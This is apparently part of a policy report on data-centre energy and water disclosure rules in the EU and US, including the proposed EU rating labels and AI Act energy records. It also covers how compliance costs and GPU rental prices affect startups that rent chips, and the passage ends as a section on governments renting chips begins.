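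PUE does not measure how efficiently the computers work, and it can get worse when they improve. Suppose the hypothetical site replaces its chips with new ones that do the same work on half the power. Its computing load falls from 83.3 to 41.7 megawatts, but some cooling and conversion losses are fixed, so its overhead falls only from 16.7 to 12. The site now draws 54 megawatts instead of 100, but its PUE has risen to 1.29. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the EU's draft rating scheme for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment.

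Evaporating water is often a cheap way to save electricity on cooling, so an operator can improve its power usage effectiveness (PUE) by using more water. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) counts only water that enters the site and leaves out what power stations use to generate its electricity. It also does not adjust for local water scarcity, so a litre used in southern Spain counts the same as a litre used in Finland.

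### Counting emissions by grid or by certificate

None of the four ratios gives a site's carbon emissions, which companies calculate in two standard ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a site uses by the local grid's average emissions per megawatt-hour. The result of the market-based method depends on the electricity and certificates the company has bought. In the EU, a renewable generator receives a certificate called a guarantee of origin for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a company that buys the certificate can count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as emission-free.

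The two methods can give very different results. If the local grid emits 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the hypothetical site emits about 263,000 tonnes a year by the location-based method. If it holds certificates for 87% of its electricity and counts the rest at the grid average, it emits 34,000 tonnes by the market-based method.

The location-based figure is closer to what happens physically when a large new user joins a grid, but it gives a company no credit for helping to pay for a new wind farm. The market-based figure does, but it gives equal credit for buying certificates from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway. It also lets a data centre run on coal power at night and cover it with certificates from solar farms, as long as the amounts match over the year. A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular generator, is usually better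 evidence that the buyer caused a new plant to be built. A regulator that wants to know both the strain on the grid and the company's investment in clean power needs both figures.

### What European operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. It applies to sites a company runs for itself and to those where it rents space to others (colocation), but not to sites that serve only defence or civil protection. The directive required operators to publish information about each site, except trade secrets, by 15 May 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) then set up a European database. Operators had to send it their first figures by 15 September 2024 and must now report every May.

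A study for the Commission, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (EY, AIT and Borderstep, 2025), lists what operators must report. The energy figures include installed IT power, total consumption, the computing equipment's consumption and renewable energy by source. Operators also report total and drinkable water use, the amount and temperature of reused heat, floor area, refrigerants, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The list omits carbon emissions. Officials can estimate a site's location-based emissions from its energy use and region, but the public cannot, because each site's energy use is secret.

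The 2024 regulation makes all site-level information in the database confidential, and the Commission publishes only aggregates. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured this clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets Microsoft's proposed wording beside the Commission's, and the two passages are nearly identical. The clause blocks disclosure even under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information.

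Kristina Irion, a legal scholar, considers this a violation of EU law. IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret* quotes her view that officials should decide what deserves protection "on a case-by-case basis". In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Lobbying does not in itself make the clause unlawful. Companies have some real secrets to protect, but under a blanket rule operators never have to show that a particular figure is one of them.

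The returns are also incomplete. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so in 2026. The number required to report may be higher than 770. *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (Irish Times, 2026) puts EU capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025, which would average almost 16 megawatts for each of the 770. That seems high for a category that starts at half a megawatt, although the 12 gigawatts may include some overhead or smaller sites.

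The averages are hard to trust because some operators have not filed returns. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports an EU-wide renewable energy factor of 0.87, based on the Commission's data. Operators with good figures have more reason to report than those with bad ones, and renewable energy certificates count towards the total. The factor therefore does not show that 87% of the electricity used by Europe's data centres came from renewable sources.

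### The proposed European labels

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each reporting site a public label like those on refrigerators. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object. That period should have ended around 21 November, and neither appears to have announced an objection. But either could have asked for two more months, so the regulation may not have cleared this stage.

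The scheme had two public drafts, in March and July. The European Commission's March *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) set grades for energy and water, and the July draft kept them.

| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 | Above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 | Above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
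| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 | Above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 | Above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 | Above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

The hypothetical site would get a B for energy and a C for water. After its chip upgrade, its energy grade would drop to a C, even though it would use little more than half as much electricity as before.

In the March draft, the label also names the operator and gives the site's region, size category, opening date and local need for cooling. It breaks renewable energy down into on-site generation, power purchase agreements and guarantees of origin. It also states, yes or no, whether the site helps to balance the grid and whether it is "ready" to supply waste heat. A site can count as ready without having supplied any heat. The label would not show total energy or water use, which the draft keeps confidential.

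The database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027 and replace them every year. Smaller sites and sites under construction could join voluntarily. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider a single overall score, a measure of computing efficiency, and partial auditing of the data. Until then, the labels would rely mainly on data reported by the operators themselves.

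The July draft changed where operators must meter the energy used by computing equipment, from the power distribution units to each rack they feed. This seems more likely to worsen PUE values slightly than to improve them, because losses between the distribution unit and the rack would no longer count as computing. Linklaters, however, expects PUE values to improve.

The Commission also weakened the rules on certificates. In March it wanted guarantees of origin to match a site's consumption in 15-minute periods, where such certificates exist, and to come from the same electricity market zone and from plants no more than ten years old. In July it dropped the time-matching for the basic indicator and accepted certificates from any connected zone. The label would separately show a stricter indicator for new capacity, and nuclear power. Mereu reports that the September version still accepts certificates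 that match consumption only over the year. Readers can partly correct for this by checking how much of a site's renewable share comes from guarantees of origin.

*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), published by a technology trade association, objects that the scheme ignores differences between sites. A data centre in Seville does need more cooling than one in Stockholm. The draft scheme tries to address this by printing the local cooling need on the label and attaching a document that explains the effects of climate, age and size. Adjusting the grade itself would be fairer to operators in hot places, but it would hide that the same computing takes more energy there.

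The labels set no minimum standard. The Commission is consulting on one until 14 December 2026 and, according to ManagEnergy, plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, so binding limits would come later. Mereu reports that the limits under discussion would require existing sites to have a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new ones to have a design value below 1.3 and an actual value below 1.4 within three years of opening. WUE could not exceed 0.4, and all energy would have to be renewable by 2030. The hypothetical site would already meet the PUE and WUE limits. If certificates counted, it could meet the renewable requirement by buying them for its remaining 114 GWh, without changing anything at the site.

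### American laws and bills

The United States has no general federal requirement for data centres to publish their energy and water use. States have started to set their own requirements, and members of Congress have introduced several bills.

| Measure | Status | What companies report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey S3379 | Law since August 2026 | Energy, water and backup power, twice a year | Board of Public Utilities |
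| California AB 2619 and AB 2469 | Signed in 2026 | Potential and actual water use | State of California |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Introduced in the House in October 2026 | Ownership, energy, water and costs that may reach other utility customers | Energy Information Administration |

New Jersey's law comes closest to the European database. Nieto-Munoz (2026) reports in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use* that operators must separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for cooling, so the state can estimate each site's PUE. They must also report their peak daily water use, which the EU does not ask for. Peak use matters because a water company has to meet demand on the hottest day. The hypothetical site uses 219,000 cubic metres a year, an average of 600 a day. If it used all of that water for cooling on the 60 hottest days, it would need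 about 3,650 cubic metres on each of them.

The public will see only a summary of New Jersey's data, because the law restricts what people can obtain through open-records requests. Environmental groups also object that nobody will audit the reports, and that reports on existing sites come too late to influence the decision to build them.

California's approach partly answers the objection about timing. *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use* (Kiparsky, 2026) explains that developers must report both potential and actual water use to the state. Officials can then compare a project's forecast with its later use, which should discourage developers from understating their forecasts. Governor Newsom had vetoed similar legislation the year before. Kiparsky calls the new laws great progress but wants further improvements. Neither law gives California an equivalent record of energy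 use.

The proposed Data Center Oversight Act would go furthest in making information public. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, would collect and publish data on existing and proposed sites. Companies would also have to disclose any confidentiality agreements with public officials, whether union workers helped build the site, and whether it is within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park. A company that failed to report, or filed incomplete or misleading information, could be fined up to $1 million a day.

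Such a fine would matter even to a very large operator. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the hypothetical site would spend about $168,000 a day on electricity, and the maximum daily fine would be nearly six times that. However, Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the bill only in late October. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

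Other federal bills would cover only big sites. *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026) describes one that would require monthly water figures and five-year forecasts, with a threshold of 25 megawatts of peak load. At a PUE of 1.2, a 25-megawatt site could hold about 16,000 H100s in complete servers. The European threshold is equivalent to about 400 H100s. The American bill would therefore leave out many neocloud sites, though it would spare small companies the paperwork.

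### Estimating one tenant's share

All these measures cover the building as a whole. They show how much electricity it used, but not which customer used that electricity, on which chips or for which AI service. A site with an excellent PUE may be training a new model, serving a chatbot or keeping unused machines switched on.

Suppose one tenant's machines at the hypothetical site draw 1.4 megawatts, enough for about 1,100 H100s in complete servers at full power. With a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 83.3 of its 100 megawatts for computing and 16.7 for overhead. The tenant accounts for 1.68% of the computing load (1.4 ÷ 83.3). If it is assigned the same percentage of the overhead, its share of the site's power is 1.68 megawatts, which is also 1.4 × 1.2. The table gives the tenant's totals for 30 days, using the site's other figures from above.

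| Quantity | Calculation | Tenant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 1.4 MW × 720 hours | 1,008 MWh |
| Energy including overhead | 1,008 MWh × 1.2 | 1,210 MWh |
| Water | 1,008 MWh × 0.3 litres per kWh | 302 cubic metres |
| Emissions, location-based | 1,210 MWh × 300 kg per MWh | 363 tonnes |
| Emissions, market-based | 13% of 363 tonnes | 47 tonnes |

If "100 megawatts" is the site's IT power rather than its total power, the tenant's share falls to 1.4%, but the tenant's energy use stays the same because it depends only on the tenant's own load and the PUE.

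Dividing overhead among tenants by computing load is a convention, and a provider could divide it by reserved capacity instead. If the tenant had reserved 2% of the site but used less, it would bear 0.33 megawatts of overhead, and its total would rise from 1.68 to 1.73 megawatts. The difference is only 3% because overhead is a small part of the total at an efficient site.

Errors in the tenant's own load matter much more. A provider without suitable meters might estimate that load by multiplying the number of machines by their rated power. If the machines averaged 70% of rated power, the tenant's computing load would be just under 1 megawatt instead of 1.4, and every figure in the table would be more than 40% too high. Rack-level meters would prevent this error for tenants that occupy whole racks. Where customers share machines, the provider would need readings from the chips, such as the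 power data that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training.

The readings must also pass from the landlord to the cloud provider, and sometimes through a reseller, before they reach the developer. In its March draft, the Commission acknowledges part of the problem by letting colocation operators collect figures from their customers anonymously. Operators that cannot get data on server and storage capacity may estimate how much of the floor their figures cover. These provisions help operators complete a report on the building, but they don't give customers any data.

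Certificates could make tenants' shares of emissions misleading even when the meters are accurate. The hypothetical site holds certificates for 87% of its energy, and the provider could assign enough of them to one favoured customer to bring that customer's market-based emissions to zero. This is acceptable only if the other customers' figures rise to compensate. An auditor should be able to add the tenants' shares to the provider's own and get the site's total.

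### Energy records under the AI Act

Developers of general-purpose AI models need figures for their own share because the EU's AI Act requires them to document each model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but need not publish it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models.

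Unlike a developer that owns its data centre and can read its own meters, one that rents chips needs its provider's data to get a measured figure for energy use. Without that data, it can make a rough estimate from the computing resources it used, which the Act allows when energy use is unknown.

Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk, takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. If the servers drew their maximum power throughout, they would use 8,950 megawatt-hours, or 10,700 with overhead at a PUE of 1.2. A developer that did not know the servers' real power draw or the site's PUE might reasonably assume anything from 60% to 100% of maximum power and a PUE between 1.1 and 1.6. Its estimate could then range from 5,900 to 14,300 megawatt-hours. Two meter readings from the provider, one for the servers and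 one for the building, would remove most of that uncertainty.

Under the voluntary code of practice, these developers should report training energy in megawatt-hours. A developer that cannot estimate it because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied essential information should state what is missing. The regulator then lacks information that the developer cannot supply. The Energy Efficiency Directive does not give a cloud customer a right to its share of a site's energy data, so the developer must ask for that right in its contract.

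Either law could close the gap with a simple added requirement that providers give each large customer a monthly statement of its computing energy, the site's PUE and the method used to account for shared equipment. The Commission can also set a common calculation method under the AI Act. Without one, a developer that counts only computing equipment can report 8,950 megawatt-hours for the training run above, while another reports 10,700 for an identical run because it includes cooling.

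### Trade secrets, security and cost

A competitor that knew the hypothetical site's annual energy use could multiply it by the local electricity price and learn one of the site's largest operating costs. With several years of figures, it could also tell how fast the site was filling up. These concerns justify caution with recent or detailed data, but less so with annual totals, because a label issued in August would describe consumption that was already about 8 to 20 months old.

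The case for keeping water use secret is the weakest, because a data centre often draws on a supply that other people need. Water use combined with a label does reveal something about computing. If the local water company disclosed that the hypothetical site had used 219,000 cubic metres, and the site's label showed a C for water, anyone could work out that its computing equipment drew between about 63 and 125 megawatts. That range is too wide to expose much about the site's business.

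Publication could also help an attacker, although the extra risk from consumption totals seems small. A 100-megawatt data centre is easy to see, and the proposed European label gives only its region. The backup power details that New Jersey collects are more sensitive because they could reveal to a saboteur how long a site could run without the grid. A regulator could keep those details confidential and still publish each site's yearly energy and water use.

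Reporting should take little extra work for large operators, which already meter the electricity they pay for. The Commission expects the label to add no burden because the database would produce it from existing reports. The Commission would also drop the data-traffic figures, which some operators found hard to supply. Reporting would be harder for small providers. One with 400 H100s in leased space may depend on its landlord for most of the figures and has few staff to collect them.

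### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Direct evidence from data centres is still lacking. Europe's database holds only a few years of partial returns, the first labels are not due until 2027, and the American laws are a few months old. The closest evidence comes from other industries. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that the affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms, without a significant fall in their profit margins.

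That result may not carry over to the EU database, because the British companies had to publish their figures. An operator whose figures stay confidential faces no pressure from customers or neighbours. The labels could create some pressure, since Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use them, and a provider that loses a cheap loan over an E grade has a clear reason to improve its cooling. Local politics could matter as much. More than three dozen towns in New Jersey have voted to block new data centres, and a developer that can show low water use at its existing sites may have a better chance of persuading the next town.

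Total consumption can also grow even as efficiency ratios improve. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If it succeeded, and the average PUE fell from 1.6 to 1.2 over the same period, electricity use would still more than double, assuming the machines were equally busy. A town deciding whether to approve a site needs to know how many megawatt-hours of electricity and cubic metres of water the site is expected to use in total, and the proposed label leaves out both figures.

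### What power figures reveal about computing capacity

Energy data can also give a rough measure of computing capacity, which security agencies have tried to track through separate reports. The hypothetical site's 83.3 megawatts of computing load could run about 65,000 H100s in complete servers. With the newer mix of chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, a site drawing 100 megawatts would have the capacity of about 91,000 H100s. Both figures exceed the 51,000 H100s needed to reach the threshold in Executive Order 14110 at 8-bit precision.

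European operators report both their installed IT power and the energy their equipment uses, so officials can calculate how busy a site is. If the hypothetical site had 100 megawatts of installed IT power, its equipment would have run at 83% of capacity on average. A rival could use that percentage to judge whether the operator had machines to spare and was likely to cut its prices. The two figures are therefore more sensitive together than separately, and a regulator could publish the energy total while withholding the installed power.

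Power figures cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, so they are more useful for checking an existing declaration. If an operator told a security agency that the site held 20,000 H100s and no other equipment, the agency could compare this with the energy report. Those chips would need at most about 26 megawatts, less than a third of what the site's computing equipment was using.

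## What the rules mean for startups that rent chips

Providers would carry out the duties described so far, but their customers would bear part of the cost. A startup that rents chips to build a product would have few duties of its own, and the rules would affect it mainly through its provider. A startup that rents chips to others, as a small neocloud or reseller, would have to comply itself, with fewer staff than a hyperscaler and fewer chips over which to spread the cost.

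Most claims about either group are predictions. Price indexes have tracked chip rental prices before and after the US remote-access rule of November 2026, and brokers have described what happened to supply. Nobody appears to have measured how much compliance adds to a customer's bill, how long checks take or how many small providers give up because of them.

### Checks, delays and lost service

LlamaIndex, a startup whose models extract data from documents, is a fairly typical renter. It owns no GPU cluster and uses about 75% of its computing for inference and 25% for training, according to *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity* (Stevens, 2026). Its customers in finance, law and insurance send paperwork in bursts, so its need for chips rises and falls quickly.

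A ten-day identity check would matter little to a startup signing a one-year contract, but it would make a three-day rental pointless. A provider could avoid this by checking each customer once and approving its rentals for a year, up to a set number of chips. A startup that uses several providers would still have to repeat the check with each one, unless the law let one provider rely on another's check.

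Establishing who owns a startup can take longer than establishing its identity. A minority investor in Shanghai does not bring a Berlin startup under the November rule, but the startup may have to prove that the investor holds only a minority. This is awkward if the shares belong to a fund that keeps its backers confidential. A provider whose chip supplier has forbidden all Chinese business may choose to turn the startup away.

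Providers may also ask what a customer is computing, and some of them sell competing models. Few startups rent enough chips to make this question necessary. A startup that ran 40 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A law that made providers ask every customer about its workload would give them many customers' trade secrets and rarely uncover a frontier training run.

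Sudden loss of service would do startups the most damage. Chinese startups could lose service because some chip sellers, as Stan reports, will not supply neoclouds that serve them. Other tenants could lose it too, because a provider that loses its largest customers may not survive. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a prediction that even Nvidia's earlier and milder limit "will definitely hurt business" for foreign clouds. A startup can prepare by keeping a copy of its models and data elsewhere and negotiating a notice period, though the latter would help little if the provider went bankrupt. A regulator that finds a violation could avoid disrupting other tenants by fining the provider or stopping only the unlawful rental.

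### The cost per chip-hour

Suppose a provider spends $2 million a year on compliance, including staff, meters, audits and legal advice, and rents out its chips 70% of the time.

| | 5,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours rented in a year | 30.7 million | 3.07 billion |
| Compliance cost per chip-hour | 6.5 cents | 0.07 cents |
| Share of a $2.35 H100 rent | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Yearly cost to a startup running 40 chips constantly | $22,900 | $230 |

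The $2 million is an assumption, and it is high for reporting alone. BIS's 2024 estimate for quarterly reports works out to about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 per company, which would add less than a fifth of a cent per chip-hour even for the smaller provider. A package that included customer checks and outside audits could plausibly cost much more.

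Even a compliance cost of 6.5 cents an hour is small compared with the differences between providers' prices. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found that an H100 rented for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and as much as $12.29 from a hyperscaler. The compliance cost would be under 5% of the lowest price.

The smaller provider can pass the 6.5 cents on to its customers when chips are scarce, because they have nowhere else to go. But when chips are plentiful, customers can move to a rival that spends almost nothing per chip on compliance, so the smaller provider must absorb the cost. With 5,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour, it would have about $72 million a year in revenue. If it normally kept a tenth of that as profit, compliance would take more than a quarter of its profit.

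Startups that rent chips are therefore at greater risk from small providers closing than from a surcharge. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that smaller providers pushed down average rents in 2025, while AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged. The rent for one Nvidia chip fell from about $3.20 an hour to $2.80. IntuitionLabs put Google's on-demand price for an H100 at about $11.06 an hour as of July 2026. A startup that had to move there from a small cloud charging $1.49 would pay an extra $9.57 an hour, almost 150 times the compliance cost. The gap is smaller for customers who negotiate discounts or need the hyperscaler's other services, but it explains why startups might support exemptions for the small providers they rent from.

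### Whom to exempt

The $2 million is a fixed cost, but a provider also incurs some costs for each customer. If an identity check costs $1,000, it adds 17 cents per chip-hour for a startup that rents eight chips for a month and about a hundredth of a cent for a company that rents 1,000 chips for a year. A rule without a minimum customer size, such as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identity checks, would therefore burden the smallest customers most, regardless of their provider's size.

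Exempting small customers from checks is safer than exempting small providers. The second option would remove the burden on small providers, but a developer trying to avoid notice would look for one that didn't check its customers, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s could pass the EU's training threshold in about two months. If small customers were exempt instead, a provider whose largest tenant rents 40 chips would have almost nothing to check, while one that rented all 5,000 to a single tenant would have to identify that tenant.

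Exempting small providers makes more sense for duties such as publishing prices or reporting energy use. The public loses little if a provider with a few hundred chips files no annual report, and the exemption may save the provider a noticeable part of an employee's time.

Any fixed limit can discourage growth. Suppose a law exempts providers with fewer than 10,000 chips, and one with 9,900 H100s considers buying 200 more. At $2.35 an hour per chip and 70% use, the new chips would bring in $2.9 million a year, but complying with the law would cost more than two-thirds of that. The provider might delay the purchase or put the new chips in a second company. Legislators can prevent providers from splitting up this way by counting all companies under common ownership together. They can also reduce the incentive to delay by phasing in the duties over several years.

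Resellers own no chips, so a limit based on ownership would exempt all of them, including one that leases 20,000 chips and rents them to a single developer. The limit should count the chips a company rents out, whoever owns them. Resellers also have their own reason to dislike customer checks, because naming their customers to the cloud company that supplies them would give that company a list of buyers to approach directly. A reseller could instead give the names to the regulator and tell its supplier only that each customer has passed the check.

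In 2023, Interconnected warned that customer checks would favour the largest clouds. Neoclouds have multiplied since, but their growth doesn't test the warning because the United States never finished the general identity-check rule. The November 2026 rule will be a better test, though mainly for providers outside the United States.

### Rents before and after the November rule

In early 2026, chips were so scarce that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting them to booking seats on the last flight out. Rental prices rose through most of the year. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index compiled by Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. By 24 November, five days after the rule took effect,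 the price had fallen 7% to $7.19.

Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that GPU Mart also credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales. The rule therefore probably contributed to the fall, but the index cannot show by how much because Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business became known earlier in the month.

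Other indexes show different price levels and, for the slightly older B200, a different direction of change. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the week to 28 November. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, compares early December with three months earlier.

| Measure | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
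|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute | B300 | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 (24 November) |
| Implied price, from EconoTimes | B300 | about $11.51 (21 November) | $10.85 (28 November) |
| Implied price, from EconoTimes | B200 | about $9.09 (21 November) | $9.52 (28 November) |
| Ornn | B200 | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) |
| SemiAnalysis | B200 | $5.52 (early September) | $6.62 (early December) |

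Two price measures taken four days apart put the B300 at $7.19 and $10.85, so a startup that uses an index to negotiate should follow the same one over time. Ornn's head of markets saw a single small drop in on-demand prices when the rule arrived, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. Most of the data come from neoclouds, so the indexes are of little use for judging hyperscaler prices.

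Long contracts seem to have lost much more value than hourly rentals. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that rents on some multi-year leases fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 in late November. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental because anxious buyers paid extra to secure future supply. If buyers are less anxious now, that premium would disappear first, which would explain why leases fell while hourly prices mostly held.

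Startups that sell AI output also face falling prices for it. Developers usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. By Liquid Compute's figures, a startup renting B300s paid 58% more per hour in late November than a year before. If its own prices halved in that time, it would need to sell about 3.2 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to cover the same share of its rent. The 6.5-cent compliance cost is minor compared with these changes.

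### Subletting unused chips

Some startups have also reserved more chips than they can use. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, from conversations with brokers, that some are quietly trying to rent out the surplus. According to Faisal, one is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month, so not all the sellers are in trouble. One broker expects developers to sublet clusters routinely between training runs. The evidence comes from a few unnamed people who arrange such deals for a living, and nobody has published the number of chips involved.

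Startups have an incentive to sublet chips they aren't using. A startup that has reserved 1,000 chips at $5 an hour each pays $7.2 million for 60 days in which they sit idle. If it sublets them for 35% less than it pays, it recovers $4.7 million. Its contract must allow this, and the provider may object to a customer that undercuts it.

Subletting could also turn the startup into a regulated provider. If a law covers anyone who rents chips to an outside party, a model developer that sublets 1,000 H100s for two months would have to check its subtenant and perhaps report the deal. Exempting occasional subletting would let an unchecked customer, the kind the November rule concerns, rent more chips than the rule's limit, even though the exemption would be convenient. It would be better for the original provider to check the subtenant for a fee, since it still runs the machines and already has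 the staff.

### Renting or owning a B300

The Information found reseller startups buying their own chips. These startups are short of capacity, so they may be willing to buy even where renting is cheaper.

*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the price of a B300 server there at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000 for an eight-chip server, or about $78,000 per chip. The calculation below uses this estimate and assumes that the owner pays $1 an hour for power, space, repairs and staff, whether or not the chip is working.

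An owner saves the rent for every hour it uses the chip and pays the running cost for every hour of the month. The number of months until it breaks even is

months = P ÷ (730 × (u × r − c))

where P is the purchase price, u the share of hours used, r the hourly rent, c the hourly running cost and 730 the hours in a month.

| Share of hours used | Rent of $10.85 | Rent of $7.19 | Rent of $4.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
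| 100% | 11 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 70% | 16 months | 26 months | 49 months |
| 40% | 32 months | 57 months | 130 months |

If the chip stays useful for four years, the owner must keep it busy 30% of the time to break even at a rent of $10.85, 45% at $7.19 and 71% at $4.55. All three rents are index prices from the past 13 months, so market uncertainty matters nearly as much as the startup's own planning.

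Rents are also likely to fall during the chip's life. Suppose the rent starts at $7.19 and drops by 30% every year. An owner that uses the chip constantly breaks even after 20 months instead of 17, since most of the saving comes early. At 70% use, breaking even takes nearly five years instead of 26 months, and by then the chip may be obsolete. Cheah's *$2 H100s* described an earlier fall, when H100 rents collapsed to about $2 an hour as the next generation of chips was arriving.

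Ornn's estimate looks much better for owners. According to Сизов, Ornn calculates that a B200 can earn back its purchase price in about nine months. That figure is for companies that rent chips out, and it appears to compare rental income with the purchase price alone. A startup buying for its own use has idle hours at night, pays for electricity and may have to borrow. Interest at 12% on $78,000 is about $9,400 in the first year, more than all the running costs assumed above. Selling the chip later would recover some of the money, but nobody knows how much.

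Buying some chips and renting the rest suits startups with uneven demand. Consider a startup that needs 40 chips a tenth of the time and eight the rest of the time. If it bought all 40, it would use an average of only 28% of them and take almost nine years to break even at $7.19. If it bought eight and rented the other 32 when busy, it would use its own chips all the time and break even on them in 17 months.

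New B300 orders also take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese report cited by Stan, so a startup ordering in early December would get its chips between June and September 2027 and pay rent until then. Chips that owners are trying to sell could arrive sooner. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. That is hard to reconcile with long waits for new orders unless the surplus chips are held by companies that don't need them.

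Regulation barely affects this calculation. If it adds 6.5 cents to the $7.19 rent, buying chips breaks even about nine days sooner at 70% use. A startup has a better reason to buy if it fears losing its provider or does not want a competitor to see its usage. But it would then depend on Nvidia's distributors for its next chips, and might have to become a provider itself to earn anything from any chips it leaves idle.

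### What startups could gain

Proponents expect the main benefit to be that one provider can carry out duties for many customers. Interconnected argued that checks at the cloud provider would spare AI startups a burden that few have the resources to bear. If a provider with 5,000 chips serves 100 startups of equal size, its $2 million compliance cost comes to $20,000 per startup, probably less than each would spend on its own export-control lawyer and reporting system. This works only for duties that a provider can fulfil, such as screening customers or metering energy, so a startup must still test its own models. The provider's bill can also help a small developer prove that it stayed below a training threshold without showing a regulator its code.

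Rules on access could help startups more than rules on reporting hurt them. The EU already gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, and public compute pools give some small firms free computing time, though mostly in small amounts. A neutrality rule would protect a startup from losing its place in the queue for chips to the provider's own model team, but in the United States it is still a proposal, and its effect on prices and investment is disputed.

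The November rule may already have helped startups outside China by releasing chips reserved for Chinese companies. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimates that perhaps one gigawatt of capacity will return to the market. That would equal around 900,000 H100s at Epoch AI's 2025 ratio of power to computing. Puklowski considers this a lot, but not enough to create an extraordinary glut. Startups can use distant chips for training or for processing documents overnight. A service that must answer users in Ohio within a fraction of a second will gain less from cheap chips in Malaysia, unless other customers move their training there and free up chips closer to Ohio.

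## What the rules mean for governments that rent chips

A government can lose access to rented chips, much as a startup can. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The ministry had a contract and could pay, but Microsoft concluded that the unit's use of the services broke its terms of service.

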